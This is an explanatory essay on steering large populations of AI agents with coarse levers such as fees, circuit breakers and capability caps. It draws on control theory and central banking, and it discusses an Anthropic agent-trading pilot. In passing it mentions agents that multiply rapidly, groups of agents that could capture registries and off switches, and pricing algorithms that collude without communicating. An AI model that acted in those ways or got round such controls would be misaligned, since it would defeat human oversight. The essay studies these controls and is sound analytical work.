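# Steering large populations of AI agents with coarse levers

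## The problem of directing many AI agents that nobody fully understands

An AI agent is an AI system that acts with authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. A system that buys a plane ticket with its user's card is an agent in this sense, unlike a chatbot that only recommends a flight. Once many people delegate in this way, their agents start to interact, for example by bidding against one another or by reading and writing the same web pages and databases. A population is a group of many agents that affect one another and that no single party designed as a whole. It is opaque when those in charge cannot reliably predict or explain its behaviour from its parts.

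Long before AI, institutions were directing populations they did not fully understand. A central bank does not know what each borrower will do next month, and a fishery manager cannot directly observe the fish. Both rely on a few coarse instruments, and sometimes fail badly. Researchers do not yet know whether similar instruments could keep a large population of AI agents under meaningful human direction. So far they have proposals, some simulations and very little field experience.

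### A week of trading between agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small group of interacting agents in unusual detail. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price, and the company turned the answers into standing instructions for that person's agent. The agents traded in a channel of Slack, a workplace chat service, where software picked agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. No human intervened once trading began, and the agents closed deals without checking with their owners. They struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already owned. The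 employees then exchanged the physical goods.

Anthropic ran this market four times with the same people, and only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Participants did not notice the difference, rating Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a seven-point fairness scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair.

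Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. The owners' individual instructions therefore had little effect on the outcome, while the mix of models in the market, which no owner could see or choose, affected it a good deal. This was a pilot among volunteers from one company, who had no reason to cheat each other. The agents were a population only in a loose sense, since Anthropic supplied all of them and wrote the rules of the market.

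### How many agents there are

Nobody has a count of the agents now at work. The most quoted estimate, from the market research firm IDC, is 79.4 million active agents worldwide in 2026, rising to 2.2 billion in 2030, according to TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026). IDC put the 2025 number at 28.6 million, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个* (2026). These estimates correspond to the number of agents that do real work on a given day, a measure that the founder of Baidu, which sells AI products, had proposed.

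Capacity is easier to estimate. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need, and counts each continuously running session of a model as one agent. It estimates that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Whether there will be work for them all is a separate question.

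Web traffic gives a third, less clear view. Fortune (2026) reported that bots made 57.5% of the webpage requests that the internet company Cloudflare saw in June 2026, but most bots are not agents in the sense used here. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that, among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52% of requests that month were to collect training data. HUMAN Security, a firm that screens bots for websites, counts agents separately and saw their traffic grow by 7,851% in 2025, mostly because there had been so little before. Rijo's *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests the firm observed in October 2026, with Meta's Muse alone sending 59%.

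Asking agents to register does not produce a reliable count either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry that runs on several blockchains and classed 49.5% of the entries as empty, 47.0% as inert copies of a template and 0.9% as genuine. Anyone trying to direct these agents therefore has to start without a reliable list of them. This is one reason to consider instruments that do not need a list, such as an interest rate, which affects borrowers even if the central bank does not know who they are.

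### Why inspecting each agent does not settle the matter

A population of AI agents could go wrong even if an inspector examined every agent and passed only the well-behaved ones. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that fill a shared database with redundant notes, which makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate.

Suppose 200 agents share the database and each saves 50 notes. Each note spares its writer 10 seconds of later work, but the clutter it adds slows every agent, including the writer, by a tenth of a second. The writer comes out ahead, even though the group as a whole loses 20 seconds to gain 10. Once all 10,000 notes are in the database, each agent has gained 500 seconds from its own notes and lost 1,000 to clutter. Each agent is still behaving sensibly when examined on its own, because an agent that stopped saving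 notes while the others continued would give up 500 seconds and avoid only 5 seconds of delay.

A group of AI agents can behave in ways that its members do not individually, even when none of them is malicious or mistaken. In one line of experiments described in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026), groups of language-model agents that interacted repeatedly settled on shared conventions and developed strong collective biases, although the agents showed no such bias individually. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents. They also hold that no existing system combines the scale, autonomy, separate goals and common rules of a real society. The experiments therefore show that collective behaviour can differ from individual behaviour, but not how much it differs among agents in ordinary use.

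### Levers, and a thermostat for a building full of strangers

A caretaker heats a block of 200 flats with one boiler and one thermostat, and has never met most of the tenants. The thermostat dial is a *lever*, something a person or institution can set to change how the whole system behaves. It is also a *coarse lever*, one that has few settings and acts on everyone, or on a broad class, without picking out individuals. The *target* is the state of the whole system that the caretaker wants to reach or avoid, such as flats at about 20 degrees.

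The caretaker cannot walk into people's homes, so he or she relies on a thermometer in the top-floor corridor. Its reading is the *indicator*, a measured quantity that stands in for the target and may differ from it. The caretaker turns the dial up when the thermometer reads 17 degrees and down when it reads 23. This is *feedback*, which means resetting a lever in response to an indicator. The radiators need an hour to warm up, and the caretaker checks the thermometer only twice a day. Both delays are *lag*, the time between a change in the system and its detection, or between moving a lever and its effect.

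Coarse levers are attractive to anyone in charge of many opaque AI agents because using them doesn't require understanding each agent. A caretaker who heats a block of flats with one dial doesn't need to know which tenants cook all day or sleep with the windows open. The caretaker only needs to know which way the corridor temperature moves when the dial is turned, and roughly how far and how soon. The drawback is that a lever can affect agents unevenly, just as one setting can leave the corner flat cold and the flat above the boiler too hot. It also achieves less if agents counteract it, as tenants do when they open windows in response to extra heat.

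Three other ways of influencing the building are easy to confuse with the dial. The caretaker can ring flat 12 and tell the tenant to shut the window, but this direct command works only if the caretaker knows who has the window open and the tenant obeys. Somebody can teach a tenant considerate habits, which corresponds to training one agent well; the database shows why considerate individuals may not be enough. Or the builder can insulate the walls. Insulation may matter more than the dial, but it is a one-time design choice that nobody can adjust when winter comes.

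*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) distinguishes rules trained into a model, rules placed around a single agent (such as monitors), and rules that apply at the point where one agent's action takes effect on another. Whoever runs an agent controls its model and its monitors, so strangers who deal with that agent cannot rely on either. Most coarse levers under public control would therefore have to act where agents interact. But training can also work as a coarse lever when a large share of all agents run on one model. If Muse really does send more than half of agent requests, Meta already has something close to such a lever, because an update to Muse changes a broad class of agents at once.

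### Three precedents

A central bank steers the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive across the economy, so households and firms spend less and prices rise more slowly, often after a year or more. Some economists want the bank to follow a published formula, the best known being the Taylor rule.

A fishery manager sets a catch limit, the total weight of fish that a fleet may land in a season. The limit restricts the boats, but its purpose is to influence the state of a fish stock, which the manager can estimate only from surveys and past landings.

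No central operator controls congestion on the internet. Instead, engineers wrote a rule into each connected computer's software that makes it send faster while its data gets through and slow down when data goes missing. People can change the rule, but a new version takes effect only as far as others install it.

These levers were developed for participants that change slowly compared with software. People take months to alter their spending and cod take years to mature, but an operator can copy an AI agent in seconds. The success of interest rates is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that coarse levers will work on agents.

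### Regulating the market as well as the agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in December 2025, contains one of the fullest proposals for levers of this kind. Tomašev and colleagues worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task that people routinely do, might emerge from many narrower agents that pass work to one another. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI would arrive as a single system, which its developer could test before release. In the paper's example, one agent finds the filings for a financial report, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trend and a fourth assembles the result. None of them could produce the report alone, so testing each agent separately would miss what the group can do.

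They therefore want agents to interact inside a market with controlled connections to the outside world. The market would have its own rules, in addition to safety requirements for each agent, human oversight and ordinary law. These protections can still work if one fails, provided that they do not all fail for the same reasons.

Fees are the most familiar market lever. An agent that adds near-duplicate data to a shared store would pay a charge that rises with the redundancy, to reflect the burden on everyone else. In the arithmetic above, a charge worth 19.9 seconds per note would make the writer bear the full 20 seconds, so the writer would save only notes worth more than that. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, modeled on proposed taxes on financial trading, to discourage agents from flooding one another with requests that are almost free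 to send. They concede that such a tax has drawbacks, and that pricing information requires a way to estimate its value, which depends on the problem.

A circuit breaker automatically pauses activity when an indicator passes a set value, for example when the frequency of transactions suddenly jumps. In the proposal it works in steps, from higher charges or rate limits for the fastest agents up to a halt of all non-essential activity. Capability caps are similar but are triggered by growth in power. If one agent creates new agents very quickly, or a group's success on test problems rises sharply, the market would quarantine the agents concerned and ration their computing resources.

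The other two levers control which agents may take part and what they may do. Every agent would carry an unforgeable cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. An identity would not steer an agent by itself, but without one, a banned agent could return under a new name. Access controls would limit each agent to the tools and data its registered role requires, so an agent registered as a "data analyst" could not run arbitrary code.

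Only some of these measures are coarse. A flat tax on interactions applies the same rate to all of them, and role-based access acts on broad classes of agents. Quarantining a particular agent is a direct command, while an identity system is closer to built-in infrastructure than to a lever.

The proposal's boldest claim is that a population of agents may be a "more governable substrate" than one very capable system. It argues that overseers cannot yet read the internal workings of a large model with any confidence, but they can log, price, slow or block the messages and payments that pass between agents. This argument has some merit, but it holds only where agents meet in a place that somebody can monitor and control access to. In October 2026, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages on the ordinary web, according to HUMAN Security's data.

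Seeing what agents do is also not enough to understand it. Anthropic had a record of every offer in Project Deal, but it measured what the weaker model cost people by running the same market several times with different models. A regulator can't rerun a real market to make that comparison. Some harmful coordination also leaves no messages to find. Tomašev and colleagues themselves cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating.

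They acknowledge that they have a future network in mind and that many of the measures still need to be developed. They also warn that a registry, a fee schedule and an off switch are useful to whoever controls them. A company, a government or a sufficiently capable group of agents that captured these tools could disable them or use them against everyone else.

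## How much control a lever with few settings can give

Suppose the operator of a marketplace for AI agents can set one fee at four levels: none, low, medium and high. Suppose 64 kinds of problem can arise there, from a sudden rush of buyers to a faulty update that makes thousands of agents repeat their requests. With only four responses, the operator has to respond to many different problems in the same way. Researchers in cybernetics, economics and control engineering have worked out how much control an operator can have with so few settings. Their results are exact, but they depend on assumptions that a population of AI agents may not meet.

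### Counting disturbances and responses

The simplest limit is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). By variety he meant the number of distinct possibilities. He imagined a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in every cell. The disturbance determines the row, and the regulator, knowing the row, chooses the column. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome.

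The marketplace table has 64 rows and four columns. Any one outcome, such as "prices 5% too high", can appear at most once in each column, so it can result from at most four of the 64 disturbances. The operator will therefore face at least 64 ÷ 4 = 16 different outcomes over time. With eight settings the minimum falls to eight, and keeping the outcome constant would take 64 settings.

The same calculation is often easier in bits. The number of bits is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of options, so choosing between two options takes one bit, choosing among four takes two, and choosing among 64 takes six. The disturbances carry six bits and the lever removes at most two, so at least four remain.

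Sixteen is only a minimum. If every cell in the table held a different outcome, the operator would face 64 no matter how well they chose.

Ashby pointed out that the law "owes nothing to experiment", since it is a fact about tables and no invention can get round it. But the law is hard to apply to a real institution. Nobody can say whether a market of AI agents faces 64 kinds of disturbance or 64 million, because the count depends on which differences the operator cares about. Ashby concluded that Hitler could regulate Germany only as much as one man can, though he added that this remained to be tested. Counting only a dictator's own responses leaves out his officials, who deal with much that he never hears about.

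### Why a crude lever may still be enough

A regulator rarely needs one exact outcome. Ashby allowed for a set of acceptable outcomes, such as the range of body temperatures that an animal can survive. If the marketplace operator only wants waiting times below one second, and all 16 remaining outcomes meet that condition, four settings are enough. But the operator gives up control over everything this broad target leaves open, including whose agents wait.

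Participants can also absorb disturbances themselves. Ashby extended the law to tables in which an outcome appears up to *k* times in each column. The minimum number of outcomes then falls to the number of disturbances divided by the product of *k* and the number of settings. If the agents' own adjustments make eight different disturbances lead to the same outcome, the operator's minimum drops from 16 outcomes to two. In a block of flats, tenants with radiator valves can deal with draughts and heat from cooking, so the caretaker's dial only has to deal with the weather.

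This escape depends on how the participants react. When a supplier fails and its buyers switch to different suppliers, the disturbance spreads out until it hardly matters. But agents that run on the same model may all switch to the same supplier and overload it too. In the shared-database example, the agents' note-taking was the disturbance, even though it was sensible for each agent.

Ashby also argued that if a regulator can cancel every disturbance, whoever chooses its target controls the outcome. The authority to choose a target therefore gives a public body little control over AI agents unless it also has a lever that can hold them to that target.

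### Does a regulator need a model of what it regulates?

The operator also has to know which setting suits which disturbance. Conant and Ashby's (1970) proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* is much narrower than their claim that regulating a system requires modelling it. If that claim were true, the prospects for steering opaque agents would be poor.

Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it made outcomes as predictable as possible. They measured this by entropy, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as outcomes become more varied. Suppose that in some state of the market a regulator picks its response at random, so that prices sometimes hold steady and sometimes fall. It could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to whichever result is already more common overall. A regulator that can't be improved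 must therefore get the same outcome from every response it might choose in a given state, so it can always use just one of them and outcomes will stay as predictable. The simplest of the best regulators thus follows a fixed rule, which Conant and Ashby called a model, that assigns one response to each state.

By that definition, a fee that never changes can be a model of the market. If "low" gives the best available result in every state, the best rule is to always choose "low", and the operator doesn't need to know anything about the state. The theorem also covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and Conant and Ashby conceded that more complicated ones could do equally well without being models. Predictable outcomes also aren't necessarily good, since a market that crashed every day would have an entropy of zero.

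Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, said the original paper on the theorem might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, tried to rescue the idea by defining a good regulator as one that, from a suitable starting point, keeps itself and its surroundings within an acceptable set of states forever. They proved that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as holding beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.

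The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham developed in the mid-1970s, is a firmer result from control engineering. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, perfect regulation against a class of disturbances requires the controller to contain a copy of the process that generates them. The copy can be very simple. For a constant disturbance, a running total of past errors is enough. A caretaker who turns the dial up slightly each day the flats are cold, and leaves it alone once they are warm, will eventually offset a steady draught without knowing its source. The principle is more encouraging for anyone steering AI agents, because it requires a model of the disturbances rather than of each agent's inner workings. The operator must still know in which direction the lever changes the agents' behaviour.

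Control also depends on what the regulator measures. Conant and Ashby noted that a regulator that reacts only to errors in the outcome can never remove all variation, because an error has to happen first. Their example of a regulator that acts earlier is a cow in icy air, which senses the cold on its skin and produces more heat before its blood cools. The equivalent in a market of agents would be watching for new model releases as well as the price swings that might follow.

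### One lever cannot hit two targets

Ashby counted the settings on a lever, but the number of levers also matters. In *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave the rule that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets.

Suppose the marketplace handles 100 million requests a day and serves 50,000 small businesses, and that each cent charged per request drives away 10 million requests and 5,000 small businesses. The operator wants 60 million requests and 45,000 small businesses. A four-cent fee brings requests down to 60 million but leaves only 30,000 small businesses. A one-cent fee keeps 45,000 small businesses but leaves 90 million requests. Allowing fractions of a cent doesn't help, because no single fee meets both targets.

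The operator could also pay small businesses a rebate, with each cent bringing back 5,000 of them and 2.5 million requests. A five-cent fee with a four-cent rebate gives 100 − 50 + 10 = 60 million requests and 50,000 − 25,000 + 20,000 = 45,000 small businesses. The rebate gives the operator more control because it changes requests and small businesses in a different proportion than the fee does. A second charge that reduced both in the same proportion as the fee would add no control.

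Tinbergen's rule assumes exact targets, levers that can move freely and effects that the government knows in advance. The rule is less strict when the targets are ranges. If the operator would accept at most 70 million requests and at least 35,000 small businesses, a fee of three cents is enough. Adding levers can also bring back the need for detailed knowledge that coarse levers were supposed to avoid. To pay the rebate, for example, the operator has to know which agents belong to small businesses, and large owners have a reason to pose as small ones.

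### Deciding more often

Some problems grow while nobody acts. For example, when requests back up, agents may send them again and lengthen the backlog. For these problems, how often someone resets the lever matters as well as how many settings it has. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of 50 rudder positions every second. The engine orders carry about 0.6 bits per second and the rudder orders about 5.6, mostly because the bridge can change the rudder more often.

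The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information each decision must carry to keep a system near its target. Tatikonda and Mitter, and separately Nair and Evans, published general versions of it in 2004. If a deviation from the target multiplies by a factor *a* between decisions, containing it requires more than log₂(*a*) bits per decision. When several independent deviations grow at once, their requirements add up, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) sets out for linear systems.

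Suppose a committee knows only that the deviation lies in a range one unit wide. By the next decision, that range has grown to *a* units. With *M* settings, the committee can at best divide the range into *M* equal parts and choose the correction for the part that contains the deviation, which leaves a range *a*/*M* units wide. The uncertainty shrinks only if *M* is larger than *a*.

If a deviation doubles every day and a committee meets every 42 days, about as often as some central banks decide on interest rates, the deviation multiplies by 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, between meetings. To control it, the committee needs more than 42 bits per meeting, which means a lever with over 4.4 trillion settings. If the committee met every day, three settings would be enough.

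| Time between decisions | Growth of the deviation | Bits needed per decision | Fewest settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 times | more than 1 | 3 |
| 2 days | 4 times | more than 2 | 5 |
| 7 days | 128 times | more than 7 | 129 |
| 42 days | about 4.4 trillion times | more than 42 | about 4.4 trillion |

A lever with four settings carries two bits per decision. Doubling the settings to eight adds one bit, whereas holding a second meeting in the same period adds two. With the same four settings, the committee could exceed 42 bits by holding 22 evenly spaced meetings.

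A deviation that doubled only once a year would grow by about 8% between meetings held 42 days apart, and a lever with two settings could contain it. This helps explain how a crude lever can work on a slow-moving economy but fail on a population of AI agents that changes much faster.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) explains that new shocks make the limit stricter. If no shock is larger than *B*, the best bound on the deviation is *B*/(1 − *a*/*M*). With daily doubling (*a* = 2), three settings (*M* = 3) and shocks of at most one unit a day (*B* = 1), the bound is three units. The committee corrects by four units whenever the deviation exceeds one unit in either direction, and otherwise does nothing. At worst, a deviation of three doubles to six, falls to two after the correction, and returns to three with the next shock.

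Four settings would reduce the bound on the deviation to two units, but adding more could not bring it below one, the size of a single day's shock. Deciding twice a day could. If the shocks come in two equal parts that add up to at most one unit a day, three settings then keep the deviation within about 0.8 units.

The lever also has to be strong enough. If corrections are limited to four units, a deviation of five doubles to ten, falls only to six, and keeps growing. Since a real shock may be larger than anyone expected, no fixed list of corrections is safe forever. Kostina and colleagues address this by letting the controller rescale its corrections. The controller occasionally uses one message just to check whether the deviation has left the expected range. If it has, the controller searches ever larger ranges until it finds the deviation again. A choice of three messages each day is then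 still enough to keep a deviation that doubles daily from growing without limit on average. The method does not help an operator whose highest fee is fixed.

All of these results assume that a deviation grows by the same factor whatever its size, that the committee knows this factor and can measure the deviation accurately, and that the lever works immediately. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that when the growth factor is uncertain, the minimum also depends on the range of its possible values. In nonlinear systems, staying close to a target and recovering from a large disturbance become different problems, and no single formula covers both. The 42-day example therefore indicates how fast the difficulty grows, but it isn't an estimate for any actual market of agents.

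### How far apart the settings can be

In *Stabilization of linear systems with limited information*, Elia and Mitter (2001) proved that the coarsest set of settings that can stabilise a linear system with one input is spaced logarithmically rather than evenly, so each correction is a fixed multiple of the one before.

The ratio between neighboring settings can be larger when deviations grow more slowly. If a deviation *x* doubles to 2*x* the next day, a correction of *u* reduces it to 2*x* − *u*. This is closer to the target than *x* was whenever *u* is between *x* and 3*x*. A correction therefore works for any deviation between a third of its size and its full size, so each setting can be almost three times the next smaller one. If deviations grew by only 10% between decisions, the ratio could be almost 21, while with fourfold growth it could be only about 1.7.

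In theory the set of settings is infinite, because ever smaller deviations call for ever smaller corrections. Elia and Mitter showed that a finite set is enough to keep the system near its target, though not exactly on it. If deviations double daily and there are no new shocks, nine settings (no correction, and corrections of 1, 2.5, 6 and 15 units in either direction) would bring any deviation smaller than 15 units back to less than one. They also worked out the coarsest combination of settings and timing, in which the ratio between settings is the same for every system and only the time between decisions depends on how unstable the system is.

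### Steering the crowd or a few leaders

More recent work deals with directing populations too large for anyone to compute a separate command for each member. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (di Bernardo, 2026) reviews a method from di Bernardo's own group that controls density, the number of agents in each place. The controller compares the current density with the desired one and calculates how fast agents at each location should move. Each agent then follows the instruction for its own location. The calculation doesn't get harder as the number of agents grows.

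The method needs few calculations, but the designer has to know roughly how agents push or pull on one another, someone has to estimate the density continuously, and every agent has to follow instructions. Di Bernardo's group proved that the density stays close to its target even if agents differ or the designer gets the forces between them slightly wrong, although keeping it very close takes stronger control. In experiments, groups of up to 100 robots, most of them simulated, formed the desired patterns. The method isn't strictly a coarse lever, because the instruction varies from place to place.

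Di Bernardo's group has also studied populations in which the controller commands only a few leaders, whose movements push the rest. They derived the smallest mass of leaders needed to produce a given arrangement of followers. When disturbances pushed the followers off course, adjusting the leaders in response cut the remaining error by up to 90% compared with a fixed plan. In related work on herding, the number of herders needed grew more slowly than the herd, but herding worked less well when the animals were too thinly spread.

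In *Micro-macro and macro-macro limits for controlled leader-follower systems* (2025), leaders balance progress towards a chosen point against staying close to the centre of the group, since they may lose their followers if they head straight there. This again assumes that the designer knows how followers respond to leaders.

Robots and sheep have positions, and nearby ones affect each other in fairly regular ways. AI agents have no obvious equivalent, although an operator could count how many are using each service. AI agents also choose between separate options, such as whether to accept an offer, whereas a robot adjusts its speed smoothly. Di Bernardo's list of open problems includes models of populations that make such choices, and the errors that arise when a smooth density represents a finite number of agents. The closest test with AI agents so far uses a committed minority, a small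 group that keeps to one choice whatever the others do.

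## Correcting course when effects are late and uncertain

The data-rate theorem assumes that a lever works immediately and that its user knows how strong it is. Central bankers can't assume either. They set one short-term interest rate, wait months to see its effect, and sometimes argue for decades about how large that effect was. Their record is useful because it includes several expensive mistakes and a worked-out theory of how far to move a lever whose strength is uncertain.

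### From an overnight rate to shop prices

The US central bank is the Federal Reserve (the Fed), and the overnight rate it steers is called the federal funds rate. The Fed can control this rate closely because it pays interest on the money banks keep with it, and a bank has little reason to lend elsewhere for less.

Other interest rates follow within days. A lender can make one five-year loan or lend overnight repeatedly for five years, so the five-year rate depends on where lenders expect the overnight rate to go. If they expect an increase to last, mortgages and business loans become more expensive. Share prices tend to fall, and the currency tends to rise, which makes imports cheaper.

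Spending reacts more slowly. A developer who borrows $10 million pays $600,000 a year in interest at 6% and $700,000 at 7%. The increase may be enough to stop a new project, but the developer will usually finish a half-built building. A family with a fixed-rate mortgage pays the same until it moves. Over the following quarters, firms sell less, hire fewer people and find it harder to raise prices. Wages and prices change last, partly because many firms review them only once or twice a year.

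*Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (Havranek and Rusnak, 2013) combined 67 published studies and found that prices reached their low point an average of 29 months after an interest rate increase. By then, an increase of one percentage point had lowered the price level by 0.9%. The lag ranged from 25 to 50 months in developed economies and from 10 to 20 months in formerly communist ones. According to the Banque de France, central banks are very confident that the mechanism works but uncertain about the timing and size of its effects.

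### The Taylor rule

A policy rule is a stated formula or condition for setting a lever. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed this one:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here *r* is the federal funds rate, *p* is inflation over the past year and *y* is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its trend. The inflation target is 2%. When inflation is 2% and output is on trend, the formula gives a rate of 4%. If inflation rises to 4% and output is 1% above trend, it gives 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 7.5%.

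The rule uses one lever for two targets, so its setting is a compromise when they conflict. After a jump in oil prices, inflation might be 5% and output 3% below trend. With output at trend, the rule would set the interest rate at 8.5%, but the shortfall lowers it to 7%.

Taylor chose round numbers to represent a body of research, and found that the formula matched the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992 surprisingly well. The main exception was 1987, when the Fed cut rates after a stock-market crash. He did not want a computer to set interest rates, because policymakers would still have to judge things like whether a rise in prices was temporary. But he thought they should start from a known plan at every meeting rather than from scratch.

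### Why the rate has to rise by more than inflation

Under Taylor's formula, the central bank raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each one-point rise in inflation. The rate has to rise by more than inflation does. Inflation erodes the value of a debt, so the real cost of borrowing is the interest rate minus inflation. If inflation rises by one point and the central bank adds only 0.8, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, people spend more, and inflation rises further.

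In a simple model, each extra point on the real interest rate lowers inflation by *a* points over the next year, and the bank raises its rate by *c* points for each point of inflation above target. The real rate then rises by *c* − 1 points for each point of excess inflation, so the excess is multiplied by 1 − *a*(*c* − 1) every year. The table gives the excess after five years if it starts at three points.

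| Rate increase per point of inflation | Weak lever (*a* = 0.1) | Medium lever (*a* = 0.4) | Strong lever (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 3.3 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| 1 point | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 points | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The strength of the interest rate as a lever determines how fast inflation moves, but the dividing line is always a rate change of one point for each point of change in inflation. A central bank that moves its rate by more than that can be badly wrong about the lever's strength and still push inflation in the right direction. Economists call this the Taylor principle, and it is a large part of why one simple rule can work in models that disagree about much else.

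Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland judge a simple rule by whether it comes fairly close to the best possible policy in each model and holds up across all of them. A rule tuned perfectly to one model may do badly if that model is wrong. Taylor reported that, in a comparison of nine economic models, rules that responded to prices and output did better than rules that responded to the money supply or the exchange rate.

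Evidence from actual economies is weaker. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) compares nine countries, using the data policymakers had at the time, and finds steadier inflation where policy stayed closer to a rule. The timing of the changes suggests that the policy caused the stability, but timing alone cannot fully rule out the reverse, since rules are also easier to follow in calm periods.

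### How lag turns a correction into a new problem

In the 1960s, many economists hoped to smooth out booms and recessions by adjusting policy continually. Milton Friedman warned that monetary policy works with "long and variable lags", so a correction may take effect when the economy needs the opposite.

Suppose inflation is four points above target and would stay there if nobody acted. Every three months, the central bank removes half of the excess it sees. With current data, the excess falls to two points, then one, then a half. If the data are nine months old, the bank keeps correcting for inflation that has already gone. Inflation falls to five points below target, rises to six points above it, and keeps swinging more widely. Even with the old data, removing only a quarter of the excess each time would bring inflation back to target, after a dip to 1.5 points below it.

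In this model, a bank with current data can correct by up to twice the excess before the swings start to grow. The limit falls to 100% of the excess when the data are one quarter old, 62% at two quarters and 45% at three. A delay in the lever's effect lowers the limit as much as an equal delay in the data.

Adjusting more often helps only if the information is fresh and the agents respond quickly. If the operator of a marketplace for AI agents adjusted a fee every minute using hour-old data, each adjustment could safely correct only about 2.6% of the gap.

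Friedman proposed giving up feedback and letting the money supply grow by a fixed percentage every year. Jefferson (2024), then vice chair of the Fed, concludes in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking* that history proved Friedman right about uncertainty, but that his fixed rule "fared less well". By the 1990s, researchers had largely turned to rules like Taylor's, which respond to only a few indicators.

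### How far to move a lever of unknown strength

William Brainard showed in 1967 that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a lever works should usually move it less. The outcome can be written as *y* = *kx* + *u*, where *x* is the move, *k* is the effect of each unit of movement and *u* is everything else. The policymaker wants to change *y* by *g*, the gap, and to minimize the average squared miss. Squaring makes one large miss count more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

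Let *m* be the average value of *k* and *s* its standard deviation, a measure of how far *k* typically strays from that average. If *k* and *u* are independent, and *u* averages zero, the expected squared miss has three parts:

(*g* − *mx*)² + *s*²*x*² + the variance of *u*

The first part is the shortfall the policymaker expects. The second is the risk the move itself creates, which grows with its size. The third does not depend on *x*, so uncertainty about outside events does not change the best move. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives −2*m*(*g* − *mx*) + 2*s*²*x* = 0, and therefore

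*x* = *mg* / (*m*² + *s*²)

If the average effect is 1, its standard deviation is 0.5 and the gap is 2, the best move is 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. A move of 2 would close the gap on average, but its expected squared miss, excluding the part due to *u*, is 1. A move of 1.6 would fall 0.4 short on average but reduce the expected squared miss to 0.8. If the standard deviation were 1, the best move would be 1.

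The idea became popular with central bankers. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, wrote that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate". In the late 1990s, many forecasters expected low unemployment to push up inflation, but the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, kept persuading his colleagues to wait one more meeting. Jefferson recounts that inflation fell below 2% while the economy added 9.3 million jobs.

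Brainard's formula requires probabilities, which may not be available for a new kind of population. In *Policymaking under uncertainty*, Barlevy works out what to do when the policymaker knows only the range in which *k* lies and wants to limit the worst possible miss. This approach, called robust control, comes from engineering. If *k* is certainly positive, the best move is the gap divided by the midpoint of the range. A range from 0.5 to 1.5 gives a full move of 2, with no caution, while a range from 0.5 to 2.5 gives about 1.3.

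If *k* might be negative, the answer is to leave the lever where it is. This could easily happen with AI agents. A higher fee per request might reduce traffic, or it might lead agents to split their work among cheaper services that generate more requests in total. An operator who cannot rule out the second possibility should find out which way the lever works before relying on it. Brainard's formula leaves out the value of that knowledge because it treats every move as the last. A small trial can therefore be worth making even if it does little to close the gap.

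### When uncertainty calls for a bigger move

Uncertainty about a lever's strength calls for caution, but uncertainty about how long a problem will last can justify a stronger response. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that a central bank may need to respond more strongly when it does not know how persistent inflation is, because a strong response reduces uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the other quantities in his model still called for restraint. According to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023), the exception goes back to Roger Craine's work in 1979.

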